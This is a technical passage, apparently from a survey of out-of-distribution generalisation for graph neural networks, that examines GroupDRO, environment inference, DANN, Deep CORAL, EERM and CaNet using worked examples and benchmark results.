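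GroupDRO drops x2 if the training data contain a group where the correlation reverses. Suppose that 95% of the examples follow x2 = y + n2, the other 5% follow x2 = −y + n2, and x1 has variance 1. ERM learns the weights (0.63, 0.41), with an error of 0.52 in the large group and 2.77 in the small one. In an equal mixture of the two groups, however, x2 is uncorrelated with both y and x1, so the best predictor is (1, 0), with an error of 1.00 in each group. Any other predictor has a higher average error over the mixture, and so a higher error in at least one group, which is why GroupDRO learns (1, 0).

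### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to contain such exceptions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds form four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, and measured worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy in the group where the network does worst. The table gives accuracies in per cent. For the last row, they chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

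| Training settings | Average, ERM | Average, GroupDRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Stopped after one pass | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Best settings found | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, since the strong penalty and early stopping both make ERM much worse. In that row, GroupDRO scores almost 28 points higher than ERM on the worst group and 3.5 points lower on average.

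Regularisation matters because a large network can memorise its training data. With standard settings, both networks classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, it is close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. A network can reach this point by using the background for most images and memorising the exceptions, which does not help it classify new waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues write that GroupDRO brings no improvement in this regime. Their results support this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, but on Waterbirds GroupDRO's was 17 points higher.

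With a weight penalty 10,000 times the usual size, the models could no longer memorise the training set, so the training method affected which images they got wrong. In the worst group, ERM classified only 35.7% of the training images correctly, while GroupDRO classified 97.5% correctly and kept most of that accuracy on the test set.

GroupDRO still overfits small groups more than large ones. With the strong penalty, the network's test accuracy was 15.4 points below its training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

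Memorisation is likely to be a greater problem in node classification with few labels. With Cora's 20 labelled papers per class, a minority making up 5% of a class would be a single paper.

### From spurious attributes to whole environments

In all their main experiments, Sagawa and colleagues formed one group for each combination of the label and the value of a known spurious attribute, such as the background. Recent extensions, including *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), still do so. The attribute need not be exact. In one CelebA experiment on recognising hair colour, where the spurious attribute was gender, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the resulting 64 groups and 86.7% with the correct groups,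 compared with 37.8% for ERM.

*Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists ways to define groups of nodes, including by a node attribute, a property of the graph or an arbitrary partition. Graph benchmarks such as GOOD supply environment labels, and GroupDRO treats each environment as a group. Researchers then don't need to know the spurious feature in advance, but they lose the main advantage of the original groups. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO can give more weight to waterbirds on land without giving more to waterbirds on water. But if a group is a whole period of a citation network, the papers that break the correlation get the same weight as those that follow it.

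The worst environment may also just be the one with noisier labels, rather than the one where the spurious feature fails. Suppose the environment with v = 0 in the worked example makes up a fifth of the training data and its label noise n1 has variance 3. GroupDRO then puts a weight of 1/2 on x2, compared with 0.35 for ERM. At v = 25 with the usual label noise, GroupDRO's error is 6.75, compared with 3.61 for ERM.

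The choice of groups also affects how well GroupDRO works in practice. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares several groupings on four image and text datasets. It finds that, with both GroupDRO and resampling, some groupings improve on the baseline while others lower worst-group accuracy.

### Groups that miss the spurious correlation

In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain when GroupDRO fails. They call a partition clean if all examples in a group share the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute. The groups can then be weighted so that the attribute is independent of the label. They call a partition imperfect if its groups mix several combinations of label and attribute and no weighting of the groups removes the correlation.

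The example has two equal-sized groups, which could be two environments of a citation network. Suppose half the papers in each are highly cited. The table gives the share of papers that are from machine learning.

| | Little-cited papers | Highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Environment 2 | 0% | 50% |

Giving more weight to environment 2 adds highly cited papers from other fields, which weaken the correlation, but also little-cited ones, which strengthen it. Whatever the weights, the share of machine-learning papers is 50 percentage points higher among highly cited papers than among the rest. Defining groups by both environment and label, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) does, would not help here. In each environment, at least two thirds of the machine-learning papers are highly cited, but at most one third of the others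 are, so no reweighting of the groups can make the two shares equal.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment on offensive tweets, where the spurious attribute is dialect, comes closest to using whole environments as groups. About 60% of the tweets that a classifier identified as African American English are labelled "abusive", compared with 18% of those in White-aligned English. GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 56.0% with one group for each pair of dialect and label, but only 35.2% with one group per dialect, barely above ERM's 34.3%. Changing the weight of a whole dialect does not change the percentage of its tweets that are labelled abusive.

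Their fix, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), also weights the examples within each group. It periodically gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses in each group, selecting a smaller fraction of the examples in larger groups. With one group per dialect, worst-group accuracy rose to 48.4%, while average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 72.0%. On a deliberately misleading partition of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 82.9% with GC-DRO and 42.9% with GroupDRO. However, Zhou and colleagues selected all these networks by their accuracy on the validation set's clean groups, so the fix still depended on knowing the spurious attribute there.

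### Inferring the groups

Without group labels, one can try to infer groups from the errors of a network trained with ERM. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues, splits the data so that the network's predictions violate invariance as much as possible. In effect, it separates a majority that follows the spurious correlation from a minority that breaks it.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, give two conditions that inferred groups must meet before an invariance penalty such as IRMv1 or VREx can remove spurious features. The first, "falsity exposure", requires the link between every informative spurious feature and the label to vary across groups. A split into majority and minority groups can violate this when there are two spurious features, because the split follows the stronger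 one and the weaker one may have the same link to the label in both groups. The second, "label balance", requires the same class proportions in each group. Without it, the same invariant features imply different label probabilities in different groups, so the penalty discourages the model from using them too. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the ratio of one class to the other was 2.87 in one group inferred by EIIL and 0.17 in the other.

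Chen and colleagues' method, SCILL, divides the data by the predictions of a network that relies on spurious features. It keeps splitting until those predictions carry little information about the label within any group, then reweights the examples to equalise the class proportions. They tested it on digits with two spurious features, a colour and a patch, and selected settings on in-distribution data. With the IRMv1 penalty, test accuracy was 50.6% with EIIL's groups, no better than ERM, and 62.5% with SCILL's. A predictor using only the shape could reach about 75%.

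They did not test GroupDRO, but their reasoning should apply to it too. If the spurious features are independent of the label in every group and the class proportions are equal, no mixture of the groups can bring the correlation back. But then most of the benefit would come from the reweighting within groups, and minimising the worst group's loss would add little.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compares GroupDRO on EIIL's groups with GroupDRO on annotated groups. Some of the figures come from earlier papers. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

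| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO, inferred groups | GroupDRO, annotated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 77.2 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.4 | 81.7 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 64.8 | 61.2 | 77.7 |
| UrbanCars | 18.7 | 76.5 | 73.1 |

Inferred groups recover less than half of the gain from annotated groups on Waterbirds and reduce performance on MultiNLI. They outperform annotated groups on UrbanCars, where the annotations omit a second spurious attribute. Annotated groups protect only against the correlations someone annotated, and for most real graphs nobody has a full list of spurious correlations.

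### GroupDRO against simple reweighting

Someone with group labels could instead fix the weights in advance, by giving every group the same total weight or by discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the GroupDRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. In the worked example, that weighting puts all the weight on v = 2. In the version with a reversed correlation, it splits the weight equally, so balancing the groups would do equally well. In general, finding the right weighting is as hard as solving the GroupDRO problem, and for non-convex losses it may not exist.

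In their experiments, equal weights came close to GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.0% compared with 91.4%) but were further behind on CelebA (83.3% compared with 88.9%). On MultiNLI, equal weights reached 64.8%, below both ERM at 66.4% and GroupDRO at 77.7%.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) were more favourable to balancing in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They found that reweighting or discarding examples matched the best methods of the time while training faster and needing no extra settings. They also found that group labels matter most for choosing between trained networks, and much less during training. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites evidence that, in large networks, discarding majority examples can work when giving more weight to the minority fails. The likely reason is that a loss of almost zero stays almost zero under any weight,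 which also limits unregularised GroupDRO.

In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), GroupDRO beats simple reweighting by 3.8 points on Waterbirds, 4.6 on CelebA and 8.1 on MultiNLI. The GroupDRO figures for these three datasets are identical to those from 2019, so they were probably copied and add little independent evidence. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, reweighting leads 72.0% to 70.0%, a difference no larger than the reported uncertainty.

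The more recent *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each example rather than each group, and uses group labels only for validation. It reports worst-group accuracies that match or exceed those of several methods that use group labels for all training data.

Validation labels are of limited use, however, if the validation set has few minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, and they warn that tuning would be noisier on a skewed one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested skewed validation sets on images, with little data and the same strong correlation in the training and validation sets. They found that the shortage of minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable.

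## The case for representations that hide the environment: DANN and Deep CORAL

IRM, VREx and GroupDRO compare losses, so they need labels from every environment they compare. Domain-adversarial training compares representations instead, which doesn't require labels. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, argue that if no classifier can tell which environment a representation came from, a label classifier that works in one environment should also work in the other. A classifier could use a spurious feature that differs between the two environments to identify the environment, so the network has to remove that feature.

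The method was designed for domain adaptation. The training data contain labelled examples from one environment, the source, and unlabelled examples from the target, the environment where the network will be used. For instance, the source might be labelled film reviews and the target unlabelled book reviews.

### Three networks and a reversed gradient

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a representation. A label predictor uses the representation to predict the label, and a domain classifier uses it to guess the environment. With Ly for the label predictor's loss on the labelled examples and Ld for the domain classifier's loss on all examples, the objective is:

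E = Ly − λ·Ld

The feature extractor and label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it by minimising its own loss. Training therefore favours representations that help predict the label but not the domain.

Ordinary gradient descent would train the feature extractor to help the domain classifier, so Ganin and colleagues place a gradient reversal layer between the two. The layer leaves representations unchanged on the forward pass but flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. In an earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer also multiplies the gradient by λ. Suppose λ is 1 and, for one of the feature extractor's weights, the gradient of Ly is 0.1 and the gradient of Ld is 0.3. Without the reversal, the combined gradient would be 0.4 and the weight would fall. The reversal changes the combined gradient to 0.1 − 0.3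 = −0.2, so the weight rises, which makes labels slightly harder to predict but environments much harder to recognise.

In the first DANN experiment, the two classes formed interlocking crescents, and the target points were rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified the source points accurately but got some target points wrong. DANN, which was also trained on the unlabelled target points, classified both sets perfectly.

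### The bound behind the argument

The argument rests on a theorem that Ben-David and co-authors proved in 2006. In outline:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + β + terms that shrink with more data

The divergence measures how well a classifier can tell the two environments apart. If a trained domain classifier has error rate ε, the divergence is roughly 2·(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for random guessing and 2 for perfect classification. DANN tries to reduce the source error and the divergence together.

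It does not control β, which is at least the smallest total error any single classifier could have on the two environments. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that computing β requires target labels, and that making representations invariant trades off against it.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where alignment is perfect and β is as bad as it could be. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. Assigning label 1 to everything between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct in both environments. Suppose the representation adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a value above 1/2 means label 1 in the source and label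 0 in the target. A classifier with no errors on the source is therefore wrong on every target example. Training may not find this representation, but if it did, the low source error and perfect alignment would not reveal the problem.

### Deep CORAL

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, replace the domain classifier with a fixed formula. They compute the covariance matrix of the representation in each environment, CS for the source and CT for the target, and add this penalty to the classification loss with a weight λ:

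CORAL loss = (1/(4d²))·(sum of the squared differences between the entries of CS and CT)

Here d is the number of features in the representation. The network could make the penalty zero by mapping every input to the same point, but the classification loss discourages this. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

On photographs of 31 kinds of office objects from three sources, Deep CORAL averaged 72.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% without adaptation. It is easier to train than DANN because it has no opposing network, but it captures only second-order statistics, as *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) notes. Its formula also subtracts each environment's mean, so a feature that averages 0 in one environment and 5 in the other incurs no penalty if its covariances are the same in both.

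### Training without the test inputs

In these original experiments, the unlabelled data come from the test environment. Graph benchmarks use the methods differently. Gui and colleagues classify DANN and Deep CORAL as domain adaptation methods, but in GOOD both align only the training environments, all of which have labels.

The theorem then gives no guarantee for the test environment, because its divergence from the training data is unmeasured. Aligning the training environments helps only if the test environment differs from them in similar ways, which is close to the assumption behind VREx. GOOD's scores are therefore weak evidence of how DANN would perform with unlabelled test nodes, which could be available in a transductive setting.

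### Alignment on the worked example

In the training environments v = 0 and v = 2, the invariant feature x1 has a variance of 1 in both, but the spurious feature x2 has variances of 3 and 5. Let the representation be the prediction itself, t1·x1 + t2·x2. Its variance is:

(t1 + t2)² + t2²·(2 + v)

The two variances differ by 2·t2², so the environments match only if t2 = 0. Alignment therefore removes x2, and the ordinary loss then sets t1 to 1. With d = 1, the CORAL loss is (2·t2²)²/4 = t2⁴, which is the VREx penalty for this example, so Deep CORAL has the same solutions as VREx at every λ.

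The signal for DANN is weak. If all variables are normally distributed, the best domain classifier outputs v = 2 when the prediction is far from zero. At the ERM solution, its accuracy is only 52%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with a few hundred nodes. The domain classifier also has to be non-linear, because the prediction has the same mean in both environments and a logistic regression on it would learn nothing.

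Alignment succeeds here because x2 is the only feature whose variance changes. Suppose the variance of x1 also changes, from 3 where v = 0 to 1 where v = 2. Then x2 has a variance of 5 in both environments, and x1 is the feature that reveals the environment. The best aligned predictor is 0.6·x2, which ignores the invariant feature. The table gives mean squared errors when x1 has a variance of 1 at test time.

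| Predictor | Training, v = 0 | Training, v = 2 | Test, v = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, t = (2/3, 1/3) | 0.56 | 0.78 | 3.33 |
| Best aligned predictor, t = (0, 0.6) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 9.68 |
| Invariant solution, t = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Covariate shift can cause the same problem. For example, words from a growing research field become more common over the years, and alignment would penalise a network for using them even if they still indicated the same subject.

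### A spurious feature that looks the same everywhere

A spurious feature can also have the same distribution in every environment. For example, a label might have two equally common values and a colour that agrees with it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, which are the training percentages of Colored MNIST. Half the examples in each environment are red, so the domain classifier can't do better than chance from the colour, and the CORAL loss is zero.

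IRM's test does detect the change, because it uses the labels. If colour and label are both coded as +1 or −1 and the prediction is t times the colour, ERM with squared error gives t = 0.7. At that value, the derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty are −0.14 in one environment and +0.14 in the other. Both derivatives are zero only at t = 0, so a large penalty forces the predictor to drop the colour.

Alignment still fails when an invariant feature is added. Suppose a shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, independently of the colour's errors. Colour and shape then agree with each other in 70% of examples in the first environment and 65% in the second, so the domain classifier can tell the environments apart only slightly better than chance. At test time, the colour is wrong in 90% of examples.

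| Features in the representation | Best domain classifier | Label accuracy, training | Label accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 52.5% | 85% | 10% |
| Colour only | 50% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The network can align the environments perfectly by dropping either feature. Dropping the shape, which is the invariant feature, gives a lower training loss, so DANN would tend to drop it and keep the spurious one.

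### When label proportions differ

Zhao and colleagues' main objection is that matching representations across environments makes errors unavoidable when the label proportions differ. Suppose 50% of papers in one period and 80% in another are from machine learning. If the representations have the same distribution in both periods, the network must predict machine learning equally often in both. Whatever that share is, its error rates in the two periods add up to at least 30 percentage points.

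Zhao and colleagues prove a general version that also covers partial alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½·(dY − dZ)²

Here dY is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two label distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1, and dZ is the same distance between the representations. The bound applies when dY is at least as large as dZ. It is loose, giving only 3.7 points in the example above, but it holds for any alignment method. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that align representations while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

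The problem is worst in domain adaptation, where training reduces the source error and leaves the unavoidable error in the target, which has no labels to reveal it. If both environments have labels, as in graph benchmarks, the label loss at least penalises alignment that makes predictions worse.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images whose digit proportions differ. In all four transfers they plot, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but overfitting to the source could produce a similar decline.

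### Aligning within classes, and matching objects

One reply is to compare representations only among examples with the same label, so that differences in label proportions no longer matter. This comparison also reveals that the colour's relation to the label changes between environments, since the two agree in 90% of the examples of each class in one environment and 80% in the other. The shape shows no such change. However, the method needs labels, or guesses at them, in every environment.

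*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) shows that alignment within classes can still fail. In its example, the label is 1 when a hidden stable feature c is positive. The network's inputs are x1 = c + a and x2 = a, where a depends on the environment. In the first environment, a is 1, and c lies between 1 and 3 for label 1 and between −2 and 0 for label 0. In the second, a is 2, and the ranges for c are 0 to 2 and −3 to −1. In both environments, x1 therefore lies between 2 and 4 for label 1 and between −1 and 1 for label 0, so it is perfectly aligned within each class, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training example correctly. In a test environment with a = 0 and c between −2 and 2, the same threshold misclassifies three quarters of the examples with label 1, and accuracy is 62.5%. The difference x1 − x2 recovers c and would be correct everywhere,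 but alignment within classes rules it out because the distribution of c within each class changes between the training environments.

Mahajan and colleagues propose that inputs from the same object, such as photographs of one person from different angles, should have the same representation. They tested this on data with a simple spurious feature and a more complex stable one. The spurious feature had no noise in one training environment, 10% noise in the other and 100% at test time. The table gives mean test accuracy over ten runs.

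| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% |
| DANN | 53.0% |
| DANN within classes | 55.9% |
| CORAL | 63.1% |
| CORAL within classes | 64.7% |
| Matching on the true stable feature | 77.8% |

Aligning within classes added less than three points to either method, and for CORAL the gain was well within the variation between runs. Matching did much better, but it was given the stable feature, which practitioners would have to discover in a real application.

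The practical method, MatchDG, tries to infer the matches. It starts by pairing random inputs of the same class from different environments, then repeatedly learns a representation that brings likely matches closer together. It trains the label classifier only after this step. On rotated digits and clothing images, just over half of its ten closest matches agreed with the true ones. Matching nodes is harder because a paper normally appears only once in a citation network, so it may have no true match.

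### Nodes with neighbours in another environment

For node classification, DANN uses a graph neural network as the feature extractor. After message passing, the label predictor and the domain classifier each receive the representation of a single node. The domain classifier predicts that node's environment, and the reversed gradient flows back through all the message-passing layers. Deep CORAL computes its covariances from the same node representations.

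Wu, Nie and colleagues point out in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (2024) that a node's representation describes its whole ego-graph, while the environment label describes only the node itself. For its real-world node datasets, GOOD uses masks to assign nodes to environments and keeps the graph whole, so edges can connect nodes in different environments. Such edges must be common in a citation network split by publication year, since papers cite earlier work.

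In the worked example, suppose each node has three neighbours, the network averages x2 over each node and its neighbours, and the disturbances e are independent. The table gives the variance that e contributes to this average.

| Nodes from the central node's environment | Central node has v = 0 | Central node has v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

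The difference disappears when half of each neighbourhood comes from the other environment. If the variables are normally distributed, the averaged x2 then has the same distribution in both environments, so neither DANN nor Deep CORAL gives the network a reason to remove it. IRMv1 and VREx would not remove it either, because the losses are also the same. But for test nodes with v = 25 whose neighbours are all test nodes too, the contribution would rise to 6.25, and a network that relied on x2 would fail.

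## The case for methods built for graphs: generating or inferring environments

IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and DANN all compare environments, so they have no effect when the training data contain only one. If the worked example had only the environment with v = 0, VREx would have no variance to penalise, GroupDRO's worst group would be the whole training set, and DANN's domain classifier would have no domains to distinguish. IRMv1 would not change the ERM solution, because its penalty is already zero there. That solution would be (1/2, 1/2), with an error of 6.75 at v = 25.

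Node classification is often in this position because there is only one training graph. Some datasets contain several graphs, but Wu and colleagues point out that the training set then usually has fewer than five. They conclude that the training method has to supply the environments itself. Their method, EERM, generates artificial environments. CaNet, from 2024, infers hidden ones, and some later methods replace environments with other assumptions about graphs.

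### EERM: artificial environments from edited edges

EERM makes K edited copies of the training graph and treats each copy as an environment. With Lk for the network's average loss on copy k, the network minimises:

the variance over k of Lk + β·(the average over k of Lk)

This is the VREx objective with the weight on the other term, so β corresponds to 1/λ. The copies come from K generators, which are trained to find edits that make the variance as large as possible. The network is then trained to reduce the variance, and the two steps repeat.

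One cycle of training has five steps:

1. Each generator stores a number for every pair of nodes. For each node, a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, and the generator samples a fixed number of partners.
2. For each sampled pair, the generator deletes the edge if there is one and adds an edge if there is none. Features and labels stay the same.
3. The network computes its loss on each copy, and the variance of these losses is the reward for all the generators.
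4. Each generator makes the edits it sampled more likely, in proportion to the reward.
5. After several rounds of steps 1 to 4, the network takes one gradient step on its own objective.

An edge is either present or absent, so ordinary gradients cannot flow back to the generators. Step 4 instead uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule that uses only the sampled edits and the reward. Suppose a node has three possible partners, each with a probability of 1/3, and the generator samples the first. With a reward of 0.3 and a step size of 1, the rule adds 0.2 to the first partner's number and subtracts 0.1 from the other two. The first partner's probability rises from 33% to 40%. The reward is a variance, which is never negative, so every sampled edit becomes more likely, with larger increases for edits that produce a higher variance.

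Storing a number for every pair of nodes takes a lot of memory. Each generator would need about 390 million numbers for PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, and 29 billion for all of ogbn-arxiv.

### What the guarantee assumes

EERM's theory rests on two assumptions. The first, invariance, is that some summary of each ego-graph determines the label up to independent noise, and that the label's distribution given this summary is the same in every environment. The summary comes from repeated pooling over neighbours, as in message passing, but nodes at different distances can contribute differently. For example, a paper's own venue might matter differently from the venues of the papers it cites. The second assumption, heterogeneity, is that the relationship between the rest of the ego-graph and the label can change arbitrarily between environments.

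Given both assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove that a representation leads to the best worst-case predictor if it is invariant and as informative about the label as possible. They also argue that lowering the average loss makes the representation more informative and lowering the variance makes it more invariant. The argument relies on the noise being independent, because EERM has the same weakness as VREx when some environments have noisier labels.

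However, these results are about the variance over real environments, while the algorithm uses the variance over edited copies of one graph. None of the theorems shows that the copies differ from one another in the way real environments do.

### Can edge edits change a spurious node feature?

EERM's generators never change a node's features. If a network ignored the edges, its loss would be the same on every copy, so the variance penalty would be zero and EERM would be identical to ERM. A network such as GraphSAGE, which has separate weights for a node's own features, could also avoid much of the penalty by using the node's own spurious feature and relying less on its neighbours.

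In a GCN, edge edits do change the averaged features, but this need not expose the spurious one. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The invariant feature x1 is y plus noise with variance 1, and the spurious feature x2 is y plus noise with variance 1/2. The network averages both features over a node and its three neighbours, which all have the same label, and predicts t1 times the average x1 plus t2 times the average x2. A generator now swaps one neighbour for a node with the opposite label, which halves the signal in both averages. With S for t1 + t2, the squared errors are:

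original graph: (1 − S)² + (t1² + t2²/2)/4

edited graph: (1 − S/2)² + (t1² + t2²/2)/4

The difference between them depends only on S, so the variance does not favour x1 over x2. The average loss therefore determines the split, and minimising it puts two thirds of the weight on x2, the less noisy feature. ERM splits the weight the same way.

Generators can be more selective than this, because they learn from the network's losses. If the network relies on x2, a generator can penalise it by connecting nodes to others whose x2 is misleading. But if the network switches to x1, the generator can do the same with x1, and nodes with a misleading x1 are more common here because x1 is noisier. The generator therefore discourages reliance on whichever feature has more exceptions in the training graph, which may not be the spurious one.

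Edge edits can also break the invariant relationship. Suppose a node's label is the average of x1 over the node and its three neighbours, plus noise. Both x1 and the noise have variance 1. The invariant predictor has an error of 1.00 on the original graph. If a generator swaps one neighbour for a random node but keeps the label, the error rises to 1.125. The variance term then penalises the correct predictor for a change that no real environment would produce.

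EERM reduced reliance on artificial spurious features in Wu and colleagues' experiments on Cora and Amazon-Photo, so editing edges can help in practice. Wu and colleagues mention that other graph generators could replace theirs. A generator that changed node features would address the problem more directly, but someone would have to decide which features it may change.

### EERM's results against ordinary training

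Wu and colleagues compared EERM only with ERM, so their experiments cannot show whether it beats IRM or GroupDRO.

The Twitch experiment used social networks of users from different regions, with the German network for training and five others for testing. The metric was ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive node higher than a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. EERM scored higher in most cases, by up to 7.0%. That 7.0% is probably a relative gain, because the largest gains reported on two other datasets, 7.2% and 8.1%, are 3.6 and 3.4 percentage points in the paper's tables. On an ROC-AUC of 55%, a relative gain of 7.0% would be just under four points.

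The 7.2% comes from Facebook-100, a set of university social networks. EERM was more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, but all the accuracies were between 50% and 57% on a two-class task. In the comparison with the largest gain, the standard deviation across runs was about five points for both methods.

The task on Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions, is to find illicit transactions. Wu and colleagues measured the F1 score, which combines the share of illicit transactions found with the share of flagged transactions that are illicit. EERM's average gain was 9.6% with GraphSAGE and 10.0% with GPR-GNN, a network that learns how to combine node features with the graph's structure. Both EERM and ERM did worse after a dark market shut down during the test period. Neither method could have learned about that change from the training data, and editing the training graph's edges would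 be unlikely to reproduce it.

The results on ogbn-arxiv give a better idea of the size of the gains. Training used papers from before 2011, and the table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method and network | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, GraphSAGE | 42.1 | 39.9 | 36.7 |
| EERM, GraphSAGE | 41.6 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| ERM, GPR-GNN | 47.3 | 45.1 | 41.5 |
| EERM, GPR-GNN | 49.9 | 48.6 | 44.9 |

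EERM did better than ERM in five of the six cases. With GraphSAGE, every difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the ERM runs. With GPR-GNN, the gains of 2.6 to 3.5 points are much larger than that standard deviation. But replacing GraphSAGE with GPR-GNN under ERM added about five points in each period, more than EERM added to either network.

### CaNet: inferring a hidden environment

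Causal intervention for network data (CaNet), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from a causal diagram in which a hidden environment influences both the ego-graph and the label. The environment is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can make two things look related when neither affects the other. In their example, a model predicts whether a social-media user likes basketball. In a university network, many users have young friends and many like basketball, so the two are correlated in the training data. That correlation may not hold on LinkedIn.

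Suppose 70% of users in the university network and 30% of those on LinkedIn like basketball, whatever the age of their friends. The two networks are the same size, but 90% of the users with young friends are in the university network. Ordinary training on the combined data would learn the percentages in the third column.

| User's friends | Share of these users in the university network | Like basketball, combined data | Like basketball, after adjustment |
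|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% | 66% | 50% |
| Older | 10% | 34% | 50% |

The last column uses backdoor adjustment, a standard technique from causal inference. It makes a separate prediction for each environment and averages them with fixed weights, here one half each. Ordinary training in effect weights the environments by how likely they are given the ego-graph, so the age of a user's friends serves as a clue to the environment, but this clue has no effect when the weights are fixed.

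CaNet has to approximate this because the environments are unknown. Each of its layers has two parts. The first is an environment estimator, which turns a node's current representation into probabilities for K "pseudo-environments". During training, Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to these probabilities and produces K positive weights that add up to 1. The second part is a mixture of experts, with one set of message-passing weights per pseudo-environment. Each expert computes an update for the node, and the layer combines the updates using the estimator's K weights. The experts are modified GCN layers in one version and attention layers in the other.

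The estimator and the experts learn together by minimising:

classification loss + λ·(the average over layers of the divergence between the estimated probabilities and equal ones)

The divergence is zero when a node has the same probability for every pseudo-environment, and 0.46 when K = 3 and the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The penalty discourages the estimator from using the ego-graph to choose an environment, and this imitates the fixed weights of backdoor adjustment. If λ is too large, however, every node gets the same mixture of experts and the estimator becomes redundant. In Wu and colleagues' tests on ogbn-arxiv, accuracy fell when they removed the penalty and also when they replaced the estimator with a plain average of the experts.

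CaNet's pseudo-environments do not have to correspond to anything real, so its gains do not show that it has recovered the environments behind the data. Wu and colleagues report that real environment labels, such as publication years, may not be informative enough to guide training.

Backdoor adjustment also depends on the causal diagram being right. In the worked example, the spurious feature x2 is an effect of the label, which the diagram does not allow for. The best predictors for the two training environments give x2 weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so averaging them gives it a weight of 3/8. This is slightly more than ERM's 1/3, and it raises the error at v = 25 from 3.33 to 4.05. Even with the true environments, the formula behind CaNet would not remove this kind of spurious feature. A trained CaNet may behave differently, since its experts are not the best predictors for real environments.

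Wu and colleagues tested CaNet on three citation networks with artificial spurious features. The table gives accuracy in per cent on OOD and ID test nodes.

| Dataset and backbone | OOD, ERM | OOD, CaNet | ID, ERM | ID, CaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 74.3 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 97.9 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 74.9 | 94.6 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| PubMed, GCN | 81.4 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 97.4 |
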